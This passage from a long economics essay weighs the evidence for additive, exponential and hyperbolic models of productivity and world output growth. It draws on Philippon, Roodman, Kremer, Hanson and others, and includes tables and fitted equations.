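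These countries are not fully independent tests, because most of them were catching up with the United States after 1950. Their growth would have slowed as they closed the gap under either model. The same problem affects *Do Mature Economies Grow Exponentially?* (Lange, Pütz and Kopp, 2016), which compares straight lines and exponentials for GDP per capita in 18 rich countries from 1960 to 2013. The straight line fits better in most of them. The paper also runs its tests from 1970 to exclude catch-up, but parts of Europe were still gaining on the United States after that. If GDP per capita itself grew in a straight line, its growth rate would be falling faster than additive TFP implies.

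Jones and colleagues also examine productivity forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which they convert into forecasts of TFP. Both sets look much more additive than exponential, except for the council's optimistic forecasts of 2017 to 2021. Where the survey and the additive model differed, the model was closer to the outcome, especially between 2010 and 2020. I don't think this shows that forecasters believe in additive growth.

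 A forecaster who believed in exponential growth, but lowered the rate after each disappointing decade, would produce much the same numbers.

The claim that growth is additive has become narrower. In February 2026, Jones and colleagues reported strong evidence for additive growth across countries and periods. The July version of *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon 2026), published by the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports strong evidence only for the United States, where it calls growth "conditionally additive". This presumably means that growth is additive for a given yearly gain, but the size of that gain can change. The paper describes the other countries' records only as "consistent with" the additive model.

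### Is the result about the trend or the noise?

The sharpest criticism came from the forecaster Ege Erdil, in the LessWrong post *Report likelihood ratios*. Erdil calculated how probable American TFP since 1954 is under each model. The data are about 50 times as probable under the simplest additive model as under the simplest exponential one. But in the simple exponential model, random shocks are a constant percentage of TFP, while the actual percentage swings have shrunk since the 1950s, a change economists call the Great Moderation. The additive model produces this automatically, since shocks of constant size shrink relative to TFP as it grows.

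Erdil then let the size of the shocks change over time in both models, and the ratio fell from 50 to 1.56. Someone who began with even odds would end up only 61 percent confident in additive growth. Almost all of the additive model's advantage had come from how it modeled the noise, which has little bearing on income in 2100.

Later versions of the research partly answer this. In a revised *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2023) gives the exponential model shocks of constant absolute size, and it still does worse than the additive model. Jones and colleagues let the volatility of both models change up to three times and get the same result. Their comparison of mean squared errors also doesn't depend on the predicted size of the noise. The Great Moderation alone therefore doesn't explain the additive model's better forecasts. But these tests use the longer record and ten-year forecasts, so they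 don't overturn Erdil's finding that yearly data since 1954 barely distinguish the two trends.

The short window limits the evidence for both sides. Philippon simulated 5,000 histories of 73 years in which growth was exponential. The additive model forecast slightly better in about a quarter of them, but its advantage was as large as in the real data in only 2 percent of all the histories and 4 percent of those in which growth happened to slow. This is evidence against a constant growth rate, but the simulations don't include a rate that drops once and then stays constant. Jones and colleagues allow two such breaks in the exponential model, and the additive model still forecasts better. But ten-year forecasts made in consecutive years share nine of their ten years, so the period since 1970 contains only about five separate tests.

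Jones and colleagues concede that "there are models with weaker convexity that we could not reject", meaning curves that bend upward less than an exponential. With a *B* of −0.5, for example, TFP growth would fall from 2.5 percent to about 1.8 percent by the time TFP had doubled, compared with 1.25 percent under additive growth (*B* = −1). The evidence against a constant growth rate is much stronger than the evidence that *B* is exactly −1.

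The result also depends on what counts as technology. Philippon's straight line includes the gains from a better-educated workforce. In a series by the economist John Fernald that excludes those gains, the yearly increases appear to shrink, although the decline is not statistically significant. Philippon warns that future growth could be lower than even the additive forecast if schooling cannot rise again as it did in the twentieth century.

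### Longer records

Additive growth cannot have lasted for centuries, because a straight line extended backwards soon reaches zero. Philippon therefore adds breaks. Using British income per person as a rough proxy for TFP before 1890, he finds that the yearly gain rose around 1650 and 1830, and again around 1930 in the American data. He links the last two breaks to general-purpose technologies. Just after each break, the yearly gain equaled 0.35, 0.82 and 3.26 percent of TFP.

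Each break started growth at a higher percentage rate than the one before. Growth may be additive within an era, but across eras it has been faster than exponential. Philippon suggests that the chance of a break in any year is 0.5 to 1 percent. The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* calls the straight line convincing for recent decades, but objects that breaks at random intervals don't explain why growth accelerated over the long run. To explain that, the breaks would have to become larger or more frequent.

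Flexible breaks also make the additive model hard to refute. Erdil counts 11 adjustable numbers in Philippon's British model and two in a plain exponential. When Erdil gave an exponential model the same breaks, the British data were 3,742 times as probable under it as under the additive model. Erdil thinks a ratio that large is more likely to come from a failed computer search or a mistake than to be correct. The result is a reason to doubt that additive growth fits long records better, but it is not much evidence that exponential growth does.

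The two models also differ in how they imply ideas build on one another. Philippon asks what would have happened if the productivity boom of the 1930s had come 20 years earlier. Under exponential growth, American output per hour would now be twice as high, because every later gain would have been proportionally larger. Under additive growth, GDP would be about 15 percent higher. Philippon finds the doubling implausible. A better microscope helps researchers find new medicines, but those medicines don't lead to better microscopes. He thinks such feedback is hard to imagine in services "short of a true AI revolution".

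### The slowdown after 1970

On Philippon's account, the slowdown in American productivity growth needs little explanation, because a constant gain on a rising level produces a falling growth rate. This accounts for the long decline but not for why growth fell when it did, in the early 1970s, which economists have spent decades trying to explain. The table compares how much TFP added to annual growth in output per hour under a steady gain of 0.025 a year from 1947 and in Charles Jones's estimates for private business.

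| Period | Steady additive growth, percentage points | Jones's estimate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1948–1973 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| 1973–1995 | 2.0 | less than 1 |
| 1995–2007 | 1.6 | more than 2 |
| 2007–2013 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

The comparison is rough because Jones's figures exclude the effect of education and Philippon's cover the whole economy. But additive growth implies a gradual decline in the growth rate, whereas the actual rate fell sharply, recovered for about a decade and fell again.

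Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has an explanation that fits this timing better. As Lange and colleagues summarise it, the inventions of 1870 to 1900, above all electricity, the combustion engine and running water, raised productivity until about 1972, when their effects faded. Computers and the internet brought a smaller wave that peaked in the late 1990s. Many of the older gains, such as connecting houses to running water, could happen only once. Gordon also expects education to contribute less to growth, partly because many students drop out of high school or cannot afford college.

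Gordon's and Philippon's accounts overlap, since both attribute the fast growth of the mid-century to electricity. Philippon speculates that growth slowed in the late 1970s as electricity's impact waned, and later picked up with the arrival of information technology. If the yearly gain in TFP can fall and recover in this way, the additive model describes Gordon's waves, and its forecast depends on when the next wave comes. Outside the United States, the gain has clearly not been constant. Measured in units of American TFP in 1947, it fell from 0.037 a year before 1991 to 0.016 afterwards in the euro area, and from 0.029 to 0.012 in Japan.

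Dietrich Vollrath, an economist at the University of Houston, puts less emphasis on technology. Growth in US GDP per capita fell from about 2.25 percent a year in the second half of the twentieth century to about 1 percent between 2000 and 2016. In *Fully Grown* (2020), Vollrath attributes roughly two thirds of this fall to slower growth in human capital, meaning the number of workers per person and their skills. Families had become smaller, the baby boomers were starting to retire and education levels were rising more slowly. Much of the rest came from a shift in spending towards services, where productivity tends to grow slowly. Vollrath sees these changes largely as results of prosperity, since richer people choose smaller families and buy more services.

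Research may not be the cause of any slowdown either. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that firms get more patents per unit of research input than before, but that the part of their growth unrelated to patents has declined.

These explanations lead to different forecasts. An ageing population lowers growth only while the share of people who work is falling, so the part of the slowdown that Vollrath attributes to ageing should end once the age structure settles. On Gordon's account, a new wave of inventions as important as electricity could end the slowdown. Under additive growth, the percentage growth rate keeps falling towards zero until another break raises the yearly gain.

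## How strong is the evidence that growth accelerated over thousands of years?

Everyone in this debate accepts that the world economy grows far faster today than it did in the Middle Ages, but they disagree about how growth sped up. It may have accelerated fairly smoothly for ten thousand years, as a larger world economy made each further increase come sooner. Or it may have stayed low for very long periods and jumped once or twice, most recently around the Industrial Revolution. There is strong evidence that growth rose after about 1500, but the evidence for a smooth acceleration before then is weak, mainly because most of the figures are guesses.

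### Infinite population in 2026

The best-known early hyperbolic fit was for population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, projected that world population would approach infinity on 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They used 24 population estimates from the start of the Common Era to 1958, according to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* Their curve was

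$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}$$

where *N* is the number of people and *t* is the year. The scale exponent *B* is the inverse of 0.99, or almost exactly 1, so a population twice as large grows twice as fast.

Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the exact day a joke. November 13 was von Foerster's birthday, and the 1960 paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The world had about 8.3 billion people on that day in 2026, based on an October figure from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026).

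| Year | Von Foerster's curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2019 | 23 | 7.6 |
| November 2026 | infinite | 8.3 |

The forecast did well for about three decades. In 1987, Umpleby published a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms finds that population was still ahead of the forecast in 1994. But the growth rate had already fallen behind by the 1980s, when population grew by about 1.7 percent a year while the curve implied 2.4 percent. Population itself took longer to fall behind because it had started ahead of the curve. A hyperbolic forecast can therefore look successful for years after the acceleration has stopped.

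TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. The paper's discussion section suggests that social, biological or ecological limits would keep population in check, as Rocha (2026) points out in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*. The failed date is evidence against extending the curve past 1960, but it has little bearing on whether the curve describes the two thousand years before that.

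### Kremer's regressions and the isolated regions

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer proposed and tested a theory of hyperbolic population growth. He assumed that until recently incomes stayed near subsistence, so better technology led to more people instead of richer ones. If more people also have more ideas, population should grow faster the larger it is. Kremer collected population estimates going back to one million BCE and regressed the growth rate between successive estimates on population size.

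Regressing growth rates on population is a stricter test than fitting a curve to population over time. Many rising curves pass close to a series that climbs from millions to billions, but a regression on growth rates tests the fit to each change separately. Roodman reports that Kremer estimated *B* at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11, on data up to 1960. At that value, doubling the population multiplies its growth rate by 2.3. Roodman's own estimate for population, from a different method and data that run to 2019, is only 0.56. Both estimates imply that larger populations have grown faster, but they differ on the size of the effect.

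Kremer's other test doesn't rely on ancient population figures. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut the land bridges that had joined the Old World to the Americas, and mainland Australia to Tasmania and the small Flinders Island between them. People in these places then had almost no contact with one another for about ten thousand years. If larger populations produce more technology, the larger regions should have developed better technology and supported more people per square kilometre by 1500.

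Around 1500, larger landmasses were generally more densely populated. The Old World had almost 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. Estimates for Tasmania vary too much to place it above or below Australia, but Tasmanians had simpler tools than Australians. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

Five regions are a very small sample, and they differed in more than size. Much of Australia is desert, and Eurasia had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate. The comparison is also weak evidence of how the growth rate changed over time. The Old World could have been ahead in 1500 because its larger population improved technology a little faster every century, or because a larger population was more likely to discover farming early.

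### Roodman's model

Roodman wanted a version of the hyperbolic equation that could take account of chance. He starts with the growth equation introduced earlier and adds a term for decay:

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{1+B} + \delta y$$

The first term on the right is reinvestment, which has a stronger effect as output *y* grows. The second, with δ below zero, represents what wears out or what people forget. When *B* is positive, the two terms balance at one level of output, (−δ/*s*) to the power 1/*B*. Output falls toward zero if it starts below that level and reaches infinity in finite time if it starts above.

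The next step adds random shocks:

$$dY = \left(sY^{1+B} + \delta Y\right)dt + \sigma\sqrt{Y \cdot Y^{1+B}}\;dW$$

Here *dW* is a small random step and σ sets the size of the shocks. A plague, or a thousand-year delay in inventing the wheel, changes current output and therefore growth in all later periods. Kremer's regression omits this carry-over because it uses a separate error for each interval.

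Roodman chose the square root for convenience. With noise of this form, *Y* to the power −*B*, which falls to zero in the countdown formula, follows a random process that mathematicians solved decades ago and financial economists use to model interest rates. But *B* then controls both the size of the shocks and the strength of the acceleration, so the model may misjudge how random history has been.

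The last step is to fit the model by finding the values of *s*, *B*, δ and σ that make the whole observed sequence most probable. This is possible because, given output at one date, the equation yields a probability distribution for output at the next date in the series. Roodman gives the oldest figures about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also prefers only one figure per decade after 1950, because recoveries from recessions in yearly data could bias *B* downwards.

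This gives a *B* of 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.05. Output reaches infinity by 2047 in half of all simulations that start from its 2019 level, with a standard error of eight years on that date.

| Data | *B* | Standard error | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
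| GWP since 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
| World population since 10,000 BCE | 0.56 | 0.07 | 2175 |
| GWP per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.70 | 0.34 | 2028 |
| GDP per person in France since 10,000 BCE | 0.95 | 0.26 | 2065 |

Every estimate of *B* is well above zero, but the predicted dates of the explosion are much less stable. Switching between yearly and ten-yearly data after 1950 moves the date by 26 years, about three times the standard error of the preferred date.

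The model fits income per person badly. Average income was almost flat for thousands of years and then rose steeply. The equation needs a high *B* to reproduce the rise, but then it can't explain the long flat period before it. When Roodman starts the fitted equations from incomes in 10,000 BCE, the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE, more than eight thousand years too early. He considers the model less suitable for income per person anyway, because people reinvest output, not output per head. The evidence against plain exponential growth is also much weaker for France, a rough stand-in for the frontier, than for GWP.

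Even for GWP, the model's errors follow a pattern. Most observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions, which is remarkably close for a four-parameter equation. But if the equation were right, errors at different dates would be independent, and a statistical test rejects this. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was successively higher relative to the model's predictions, while growth since 1960 has been slower than predicted. When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it assigned a probability of roughly one in ten to the level of output the world reached by 1820. This modest failure is what one would expect if the Industrial Revolution was partly a jump.

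Roodman's model, when fitted to a million years of data, implies that growth would never have taken off in about 98 percent of histories that began like ours. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been lucky, and that only the lucky histories contain anyone to study them, or that the model may leave out something important. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because a single equation has to cover the time both before and after language.

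### How much of the ancient data is guesswork?

Nobody has measured output in 3000 BCE, so Roodman has to rely on estimates of population and average income. His population figures for years before 1500 come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas. For income, he uses the subsistence figure for 10,000 BCE and the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for the years 1 and 1000. He fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell in step with population.

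His GWP series since 10,000 BCE has 36 data points, counting one per decade after 1950. Of these, 21 are from before 1500, and 18 of the 21 rely on incomes filled in this way. The method can get the direction of income changes wrong. It shows average income falling between 1300 and 1400 because population fell, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. An older series by economist Brad De Long shows income rising between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's shows it falling slightly.

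Estimated ancient incomes hardly change, so estimates of ancient GWP mostly track population. Published estimates of ancient population rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures for decades, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's numbers for 10,000 to 400 BCE to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

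Population figures for earlier periods are less reliable. A 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss puts the human population at 500,000 for the period between a million and half a million years ago. Roodman noticed that multiplying the area and population density given in the paper yields almost 10 million. When he wrote to Weiss about this, Weiss readily assumed the paper contained a mistake.

A database that climate researchers use gives a rough idea of how uncertain historical population estimates are. Its margin of uncertainty for world population is 1 percent in 2000, 25 percent in 1700, 75 percent in the year 1 and 100 percent in 10,000 BCE. These margins matter for interpreting the growth rates below, which are calculated from Roodman's population series.

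| Period | Population at start and end, millions | Growth, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 5 to 50 | 0.06 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 to 168 | 0.12 |
| 1–1000 | 168 to 265 | 0.05 |
| 1000–1500 | 265 to 438 | 0.10 |
| 1500–1820 | 438 to 1,042 | 0.27 |
| 1820–1913 | 1,042 to 1,793 | 0.59 |

Growth rises clearly after 1500 CE. It also rises after 5000 BCE, if we trust the oldest figures, but it shows no clear trend in the 2,500 years before 1500 CE.

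Averages over longer periods seem to show that population growth accelerated before 1500, but a modest error in the estimate for the year 1 would remove the acceleration. Population grew by about 0.037 percent a year from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and by 0.064 percent a year from then to 1500, if 168 million people were alive in the year 1. If there were 252 million instead, which is well within the margin of error, the two rates become 0.041 and 0.037 percent, a slight slowdown.

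Roodman tested whether such errors matter by raising or lowering all the old GWP figures together, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the most ancient. His estimate of *B* stayed between 0.49 and 0.62. The test is reassuring about the overall acceleration, because world growth has risen nearly a hundredfold since ancient times and errors of this size are too small to explain that rise. But shifting all the old figures in the same direction preserves the shape of the curve between them, so the test doesn't check for an error at one date, such as the year 1, or show whether growth rose steadily before 1500.

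### Does the record show one trend or a few jumps?

Garfinkel, a researcher who had long studied premodern growth as a hobby, concluded that growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found "approximately nothing to suggest" that this continued an older hyperbolic trend. A single transition from slow to fast growth explains the evidence at least as well. Garfinkel also notes that Roodman mostly compares hyperbolic growth with a constant growth rate throughout history. Almost nobody believes the rate was constant, so rejecting that view doesn't help to choose between a smooth acceleration and a jump.

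Garfinkel defined the hypothesis as a growth rate roughly proportional to the size of the economy, which means a *B* of 1. Roodman replied that what matters is whether *B* exceeds 0, since growth accelerates at any positive value. Evidence against a *B* of 1 therefore counts against Kremer's estimate but not against Roodman's.

Roodman asks the right question, but the early data don't show that his answer is correct. Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population up to 1700 and found a plausible range for *B* from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes both zero, which would mean no acceleration before the Industrial Revolution, and values only slightly below Roodman's estimate. So most of the statistical support for a positive *B* comes from the contrast between the distant past and the last few centuries, and a single jump in the growth rate would produce the same contrast.

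In comments on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show an acceleration. But he thought that without them, people should go back to whatever they found more plausible beforehand, which for him was continuous acceleration with random ups and downs. A model with three separate growth rates has more adjustable numbers, so it should fit the data better even if it is wrong. It also fits the period after 1500 poorly, because growth kept rising for centuries instead of switching from one rate to another.

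Garfinkel answered that a transition can take a few hundred years, so the gradual rise after 1500 is compatible with both views. Part of the rise may also have been a one-off effect of maize and potatoes from the Americas, which allowed populations elsewhere to grow.

Archaeology could in principle provide better evidence on the earlier period. Researchers count radiocarbon-dated remains in a region and treat the number from each century as a rough measure of how many people lived there. Garfinkel found that these records often show a burst of growth in a particular millennium, which researchers tend to link to the start of intensive farming. This looks more like a set of regional jumps than a smooth rise. Christiano doubted that the method works when people are changing how they live, because farmers and hunters leave different remains. He also suspected that some researchers had used the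 burst itself to date the start of intensive farming. Garfinkel considers the radiocarbon records among the better ones, but still saw about a one-in-three chance that they are useless for settling this question.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how much weight to give historians' accounts. Garfinkel finds it natural that societies of foragers, farmers and factory workers would grow at different speeds. Modern countries offer a parallel, because some have stagnated for decades under bad institutions and then grown very fast once the obstacle was gone, without any great change in population. Christiano objected that the many differences between farming and industrial societies can explain a jump in growth only if they arose at about the same time, because growth would have risen smoothly if they had arisen one by one.

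The record before 1500 seems too poor to settle which of these views is right. Roodman himself is open to the idea that growth accelerates in episodes, and has said he gives significant weight to the possibility that all of them are in the past.

### Hanson's three modes

The best-developed model of separate jumps comes from the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, describes two million years of world output as three exponentials, each of which grew steadily and eventually outgrew the one before. The model combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *z* as

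$$Y = \left(x^{a} + z^{a}\right)^{1/a}$$

The higher the parameter *a*, the more abruptly growth switches to the faster mode, and a value near zero means the two modes blend slowly. Hanson estimates 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, which makes it sharp, and 0.094 for the change to industry, which makes it very gradual. He suggests they differed because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming improved each other.

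| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 2020 |

Hanson's model has an average error of 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best-fitting hyperbola. But his model has eight adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier to achieve than with the three in a simple hyperbola. He also relies on De Long's output series and on the 1984 population estimate with the apparent mistake.

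The model's growth forecast has failed. When the old and new modes are equal, which the model puts in 2020, growth should be halfway between their rates, at about 5.5 percent a year, and then climb towards 11 percent. World growth has stayed close to 3 percent. One reason may be that De Long multiplied growth between 1800 and 2000 by an extra factor of four to allow for new and better products, which makes the industrial mode look faster than it does in ordinary statistics. An alternative version, which adds four exponentials together, gives a current doubling time of 15 years, closer to the actual 20 to 30 years but still too short.

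Hanson also asks why a faster mode did not start earlier. His simplest answer is that some modes become possible only once the economy is large, dense or advanced enough. Another is that people in a larger economy make more attempts, and so are more likely to find a new mode. If either is true, growth still speeds up as the economy gets larger, and smooth acceleration is hard to distinguish from separate modes over very long periods.

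### A single transition

Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott, in "Malthus to Solow" (2002), need only one change. In their model, people always know two ways of producing goods. The first uses land, as farming does, and its productivity grows slowly. The second uses only labour and capital, and its productivity *A* grows faster but starts so low that nobody can use it at a profit. Firms adopt it once

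$$A > \left(\frac{r}{\theta}\right)^{\theta}\left(\frac{w}{1-\theta}\right)^{1-\theta}$$

where *r* is the cost of renting capital, *w* is the wage and θ is capital's share of income in the second method. The right-hand side is the cost of the capital and labour needed to make one unit of output when *A* equals 1.

For centuries the second method improves without anyone using it, so nothing visible changes. Then *A* passes the threshold, production moves away from land over several generations, and a growing population no longer pushes wages down as it did before. Growth rises to the rate the second method allows and stays there. The model therefore assumes steady modern growth, as do the theories built on Kaldor's facts. Another jump in growth would require a third method, presumably one that uses less of whatever is scarce in the modern economy, just as the second method uses no land.

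### When productivity growth began in England

England has unusually good records of wages and population, which makes it possible to study the transition directly. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870. In its simplest form, their method rests on one equation:

$$\log W = c + \log A - \alpha \log L$$

where *W* is the real daily wage, *A* is productivity, *L* is the number of workers and *c* is a constant. Land is fixed, so wages fall as the population grows, and α measures by how much. The Black Death provides an estimate of α, because plague drastically reduced the population for reasons that had nothing to do with technology. Once α is known, any change in wages that population does not explain counts as a change in productivity.

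Between 1300 and 1450, plagues halved the English population and wages rose substantially. Then the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. Wages and population did not begin to rise together until the seventeenth century.

Bouscasse and colleagues estimate no productivity growth before 1600, about 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and about 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster output growth of the Industrial Revolution to land becoming less important, because steam power meant energy no longer had to come from fields and forests. This mechanism is close to the one in Hansen and Prescott's model.

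The results are hard to reconcile with a sudden jump in growth around 1800, because productivity had already been growing for two centuries by then. Growth took about three hundred years to rise to modern rates. Even 5 percent per decade is only about 0.5 percent a year, well below the 1.6 percent a year in Philippon's data for the United States since 1890.

Bouscasse and colleagues' estimates for England also fit poorly with a smooth acceleration over thousands of years, which would imply some growth between 1250 and 1600. But they note that the very slow growth in Kremer's data for 1200 to 1500 is within their margin of error. England was also a small part of the world economy, and its technology depended partly on ideas from elsewhere.

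The method also assumes that employers paid workers the value of what they added to output, a strong assumption for medieval England. Estimates of English productivity depend heavily on the method used. An earlier series by Gregory Clark, based on wages, rents and returns on capital, implies that productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850, which agrees better with estimates for farming.

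Their research also weakens an assumption behind the long-run world series. Kremer treated incomes as fixed near subsistence, on the theory that any gain soon led to more children. In England this happened very slowly. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points per decade, and it took more than a century to make up half of the population lost to a plague. Incomes could stay far above subsistence for several hundred years. If the same was true elsewhere, population is a poor guide to output even over centuries, and the ancient GWP figures are less certain than the population figures.

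### What each reading implies about another jump

If growth has accelerated smoothly with the size of the economy, further acceleration is normal, and the steady growth of the past century is the exception that needs explaining. If growth comes in separate modes, another jump is possible but may not come soon. If there was a single transition that is now over, the historical record gives no particular reason to expect a second.

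Hanson estimated the next jump in growth by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones. In his preferred model, each new mode was more than a hundred times faster than the last, so the next would double output about every two weeks. His estimate of when the jump would come is less convincing. If the industrial mode lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or hunting did, the jump should have come in 1976 or 1996. The version with four exponentials gives dates from 1963 to 2162. Two or three past transitions are too few to support a forecast of either speed or timing.

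Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* that even if growth came in separate modes rather than accelerating smoothly, there is still a good chance of explosive growth this century, though the argument for it is somewhat weaker. Garfinkel sees less reason to expect an explosion than the hyperbolic curve suggests. Korotayev, who has fitted hyperbolic curves himself, interprets the date at which they reach infinity as a turning point after which change gradually slows.

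Much of this disagreement is about whether to measure the time between jumps in years or in doublings of output. Two jumps in about 12,000 years suggest that the chance of another is less than 2 percent per century. But in Roodman's series, world output doubled about eight times between 10,000 BCE and 1700 and has doubled another seven and a half times since, so someone who expects a jump after a certain number of doublings would think the next one is nearly due. Counting doublings makes sense if larger economies make more discoveries, as Kremer and Hanson suppose, while counting years makes more sense if past jumps depended on rare events, such as a change of climate or an unusual set of institutions in one country.

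## Which trend do the data alone favour?

Each curve fits the record its supporters prefer, so a harder test is to apply it to the other record. The hyperbola fitted to twelve thousand years of world output implies much faster growth than the world has had since about 1980. Extending steady 2 percent growth backwards puts Americans of the 1790s at bare subsistence and their grandparents below it. The hyperbola's error is smaller, but more recent.

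### The hyperbola since 1960

Roodman's model predicts too little output for the Industrial Revolution and too much since 1960. That comparison is lenient because the model was fitted to the same data it was predicting. When Roodman repeated it, fitting the model each time only to earlier observations, the pattern became more pronounced. Davidson reports that output in 1980 fell between the 40th and 50th percentiles of the predicted range, and output in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019 fell between the 20th and 30th.

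None of these readings is surprising alone. If the errors were independent, the probability of four in a row below the 30th percentile would be less than 1 percent. But nobody chose those four dates in advance, and growth in one decade tends to resemble growth in the decade before. The model does not account for this resemblance. Davidson considers the slowdown a moderate reason to distrust the model, which seems fair.

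The countdown formula gives growth of 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5 percent, in 2019 for a pure hyperbola that ends in 2047, without shocks or depreciation. World output grew by 2.9 percent that year and by 3.6 percent a year from 2010 to 2019, so the curve implies about twice the actual rate.

In the fitted equation, growth depends on the level of output, so the same comparison is possible for earlier periods. The middle column below gives the equation's prediction for each period, starting from actual output at the beginning of the period and again excluding shocks and depreciation.

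| Period | Growth implied by the fitted equation, percent a year | Actual growth of GWP, percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1960 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
| 1960–1970 | 2.3 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.9 | 3.1 |
| 1990–2000 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| 2000–2010 | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

For a century after 1870, the world economy grew faster than the equation predicts for its size, and in the 1950s and 1960s it grew more than twice as fast. That growth raised output to a level at which the equation predicts growth of 5, 6 and 7 percent, but actual growth fell back to between 3 and 4 percent.

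Growth has paused before and then accelerated again. Davidson compares the slowdown since 1970 with two earlier ones, from 200 BCE to 1000 CE and from 1200 to 1400. The current slowdown is the shortest in years but by far the largest in output, because the world economy has grown 5.4 times since 1970, compared with 1.7 times in the first slowdown and not at all in the second. Output is the fairer measure here because the hyperbolic model ties growth to it, and the size of the current slowdown by this measure suggests that the recent shortfall has a systematic cause.

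### Frontier income since 1900

The shortfall is larger in the richest countries, where growth stopped accelerating around 1900. Davidson counts about 120 years without acceleration, during which output grew 10- to 15-fold. Whether measured in years or in output growth, this shortfall is two to three times as large as the one in world output.

Davidson also cites the hyperbolic model fitted to French income per person, in which every observation after 1870 lies below the median prediction and most lie between the 20th and 35th percentiles. I would not put much weight on this. Starting from French income in 1950, the fitted equation implies growth of about 0.8 percent a year over the next two decades, but actual growth was 4 percent, so income can't have been surprisingly low at each step through the postwar boom. The low percentiles probably arise because the simulations start in 10,000 BCE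 and most of them explode thousands of years too early. The French shortfall is clearer after 2000, when the equation implies growth of 3.7 percent a year and actual growth was 0.7 percent.

### The exponential before 1800

Steady growth has the opposite problem, because projected far enough back it implies incomes too low for anyone to survive on. American income per person was a little over $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 prices, roughly 80 times the subsistence income in Roodman's series. If we project 2 percent annual growth backwards, income halves every 35 years and reaches subsistence after about 220 years, in the 1790s. At 1.8 percent, it takes about 245 years.

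If world output had grown at a steady 3 percent a year to reach $74 trillion in 2019, its level in about 1656 would have been the same as in 10,000 BCE. Roodman's series puts world output in 1600 at $350 billion, more than 200 times the 10,000 BCE level.

If income per person has risen 80-fold since farming began 12,000 years ago, it has grown by an average of less than 0.04 percent a year. The growth rate must therefore once have been far lower.

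Few economists would see this as a problem, because they apply the 2 percent trend only to the period since the late nineteenth century. That restriction is reasonable, but it implies that growth rates can change, and the trend alone cannot be used to predict when they will change again.

The formal forecasts hide this concession in an assumption. Davidson describes two econometric projections to 2100 in which growth in year *t* is

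$$g_t = \mu + u_t$$

where μ is a constant and *u* is a fluctuation that averages zero in the long run. Both projections use data since 1900 and expect growth of about 2 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1 percent. Explosive growth would be more than 25 standard deviations from the mean, which makes it practically impossible. But the model has no way to represent a lasting increase. As Davidson notes, it would report a constant long-run average even if its data showed clear acceleration.

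The exponential is nevertheless clearly better for short forecasts. A forecaster in 2010 who extended the average growth rate of the previous twenty years would have been wrong by about 0.1 percentage points a year up to 2019, compared with almost 4 points for the hyperbolic equation.

### Did the singularity get cancelled in 1960?

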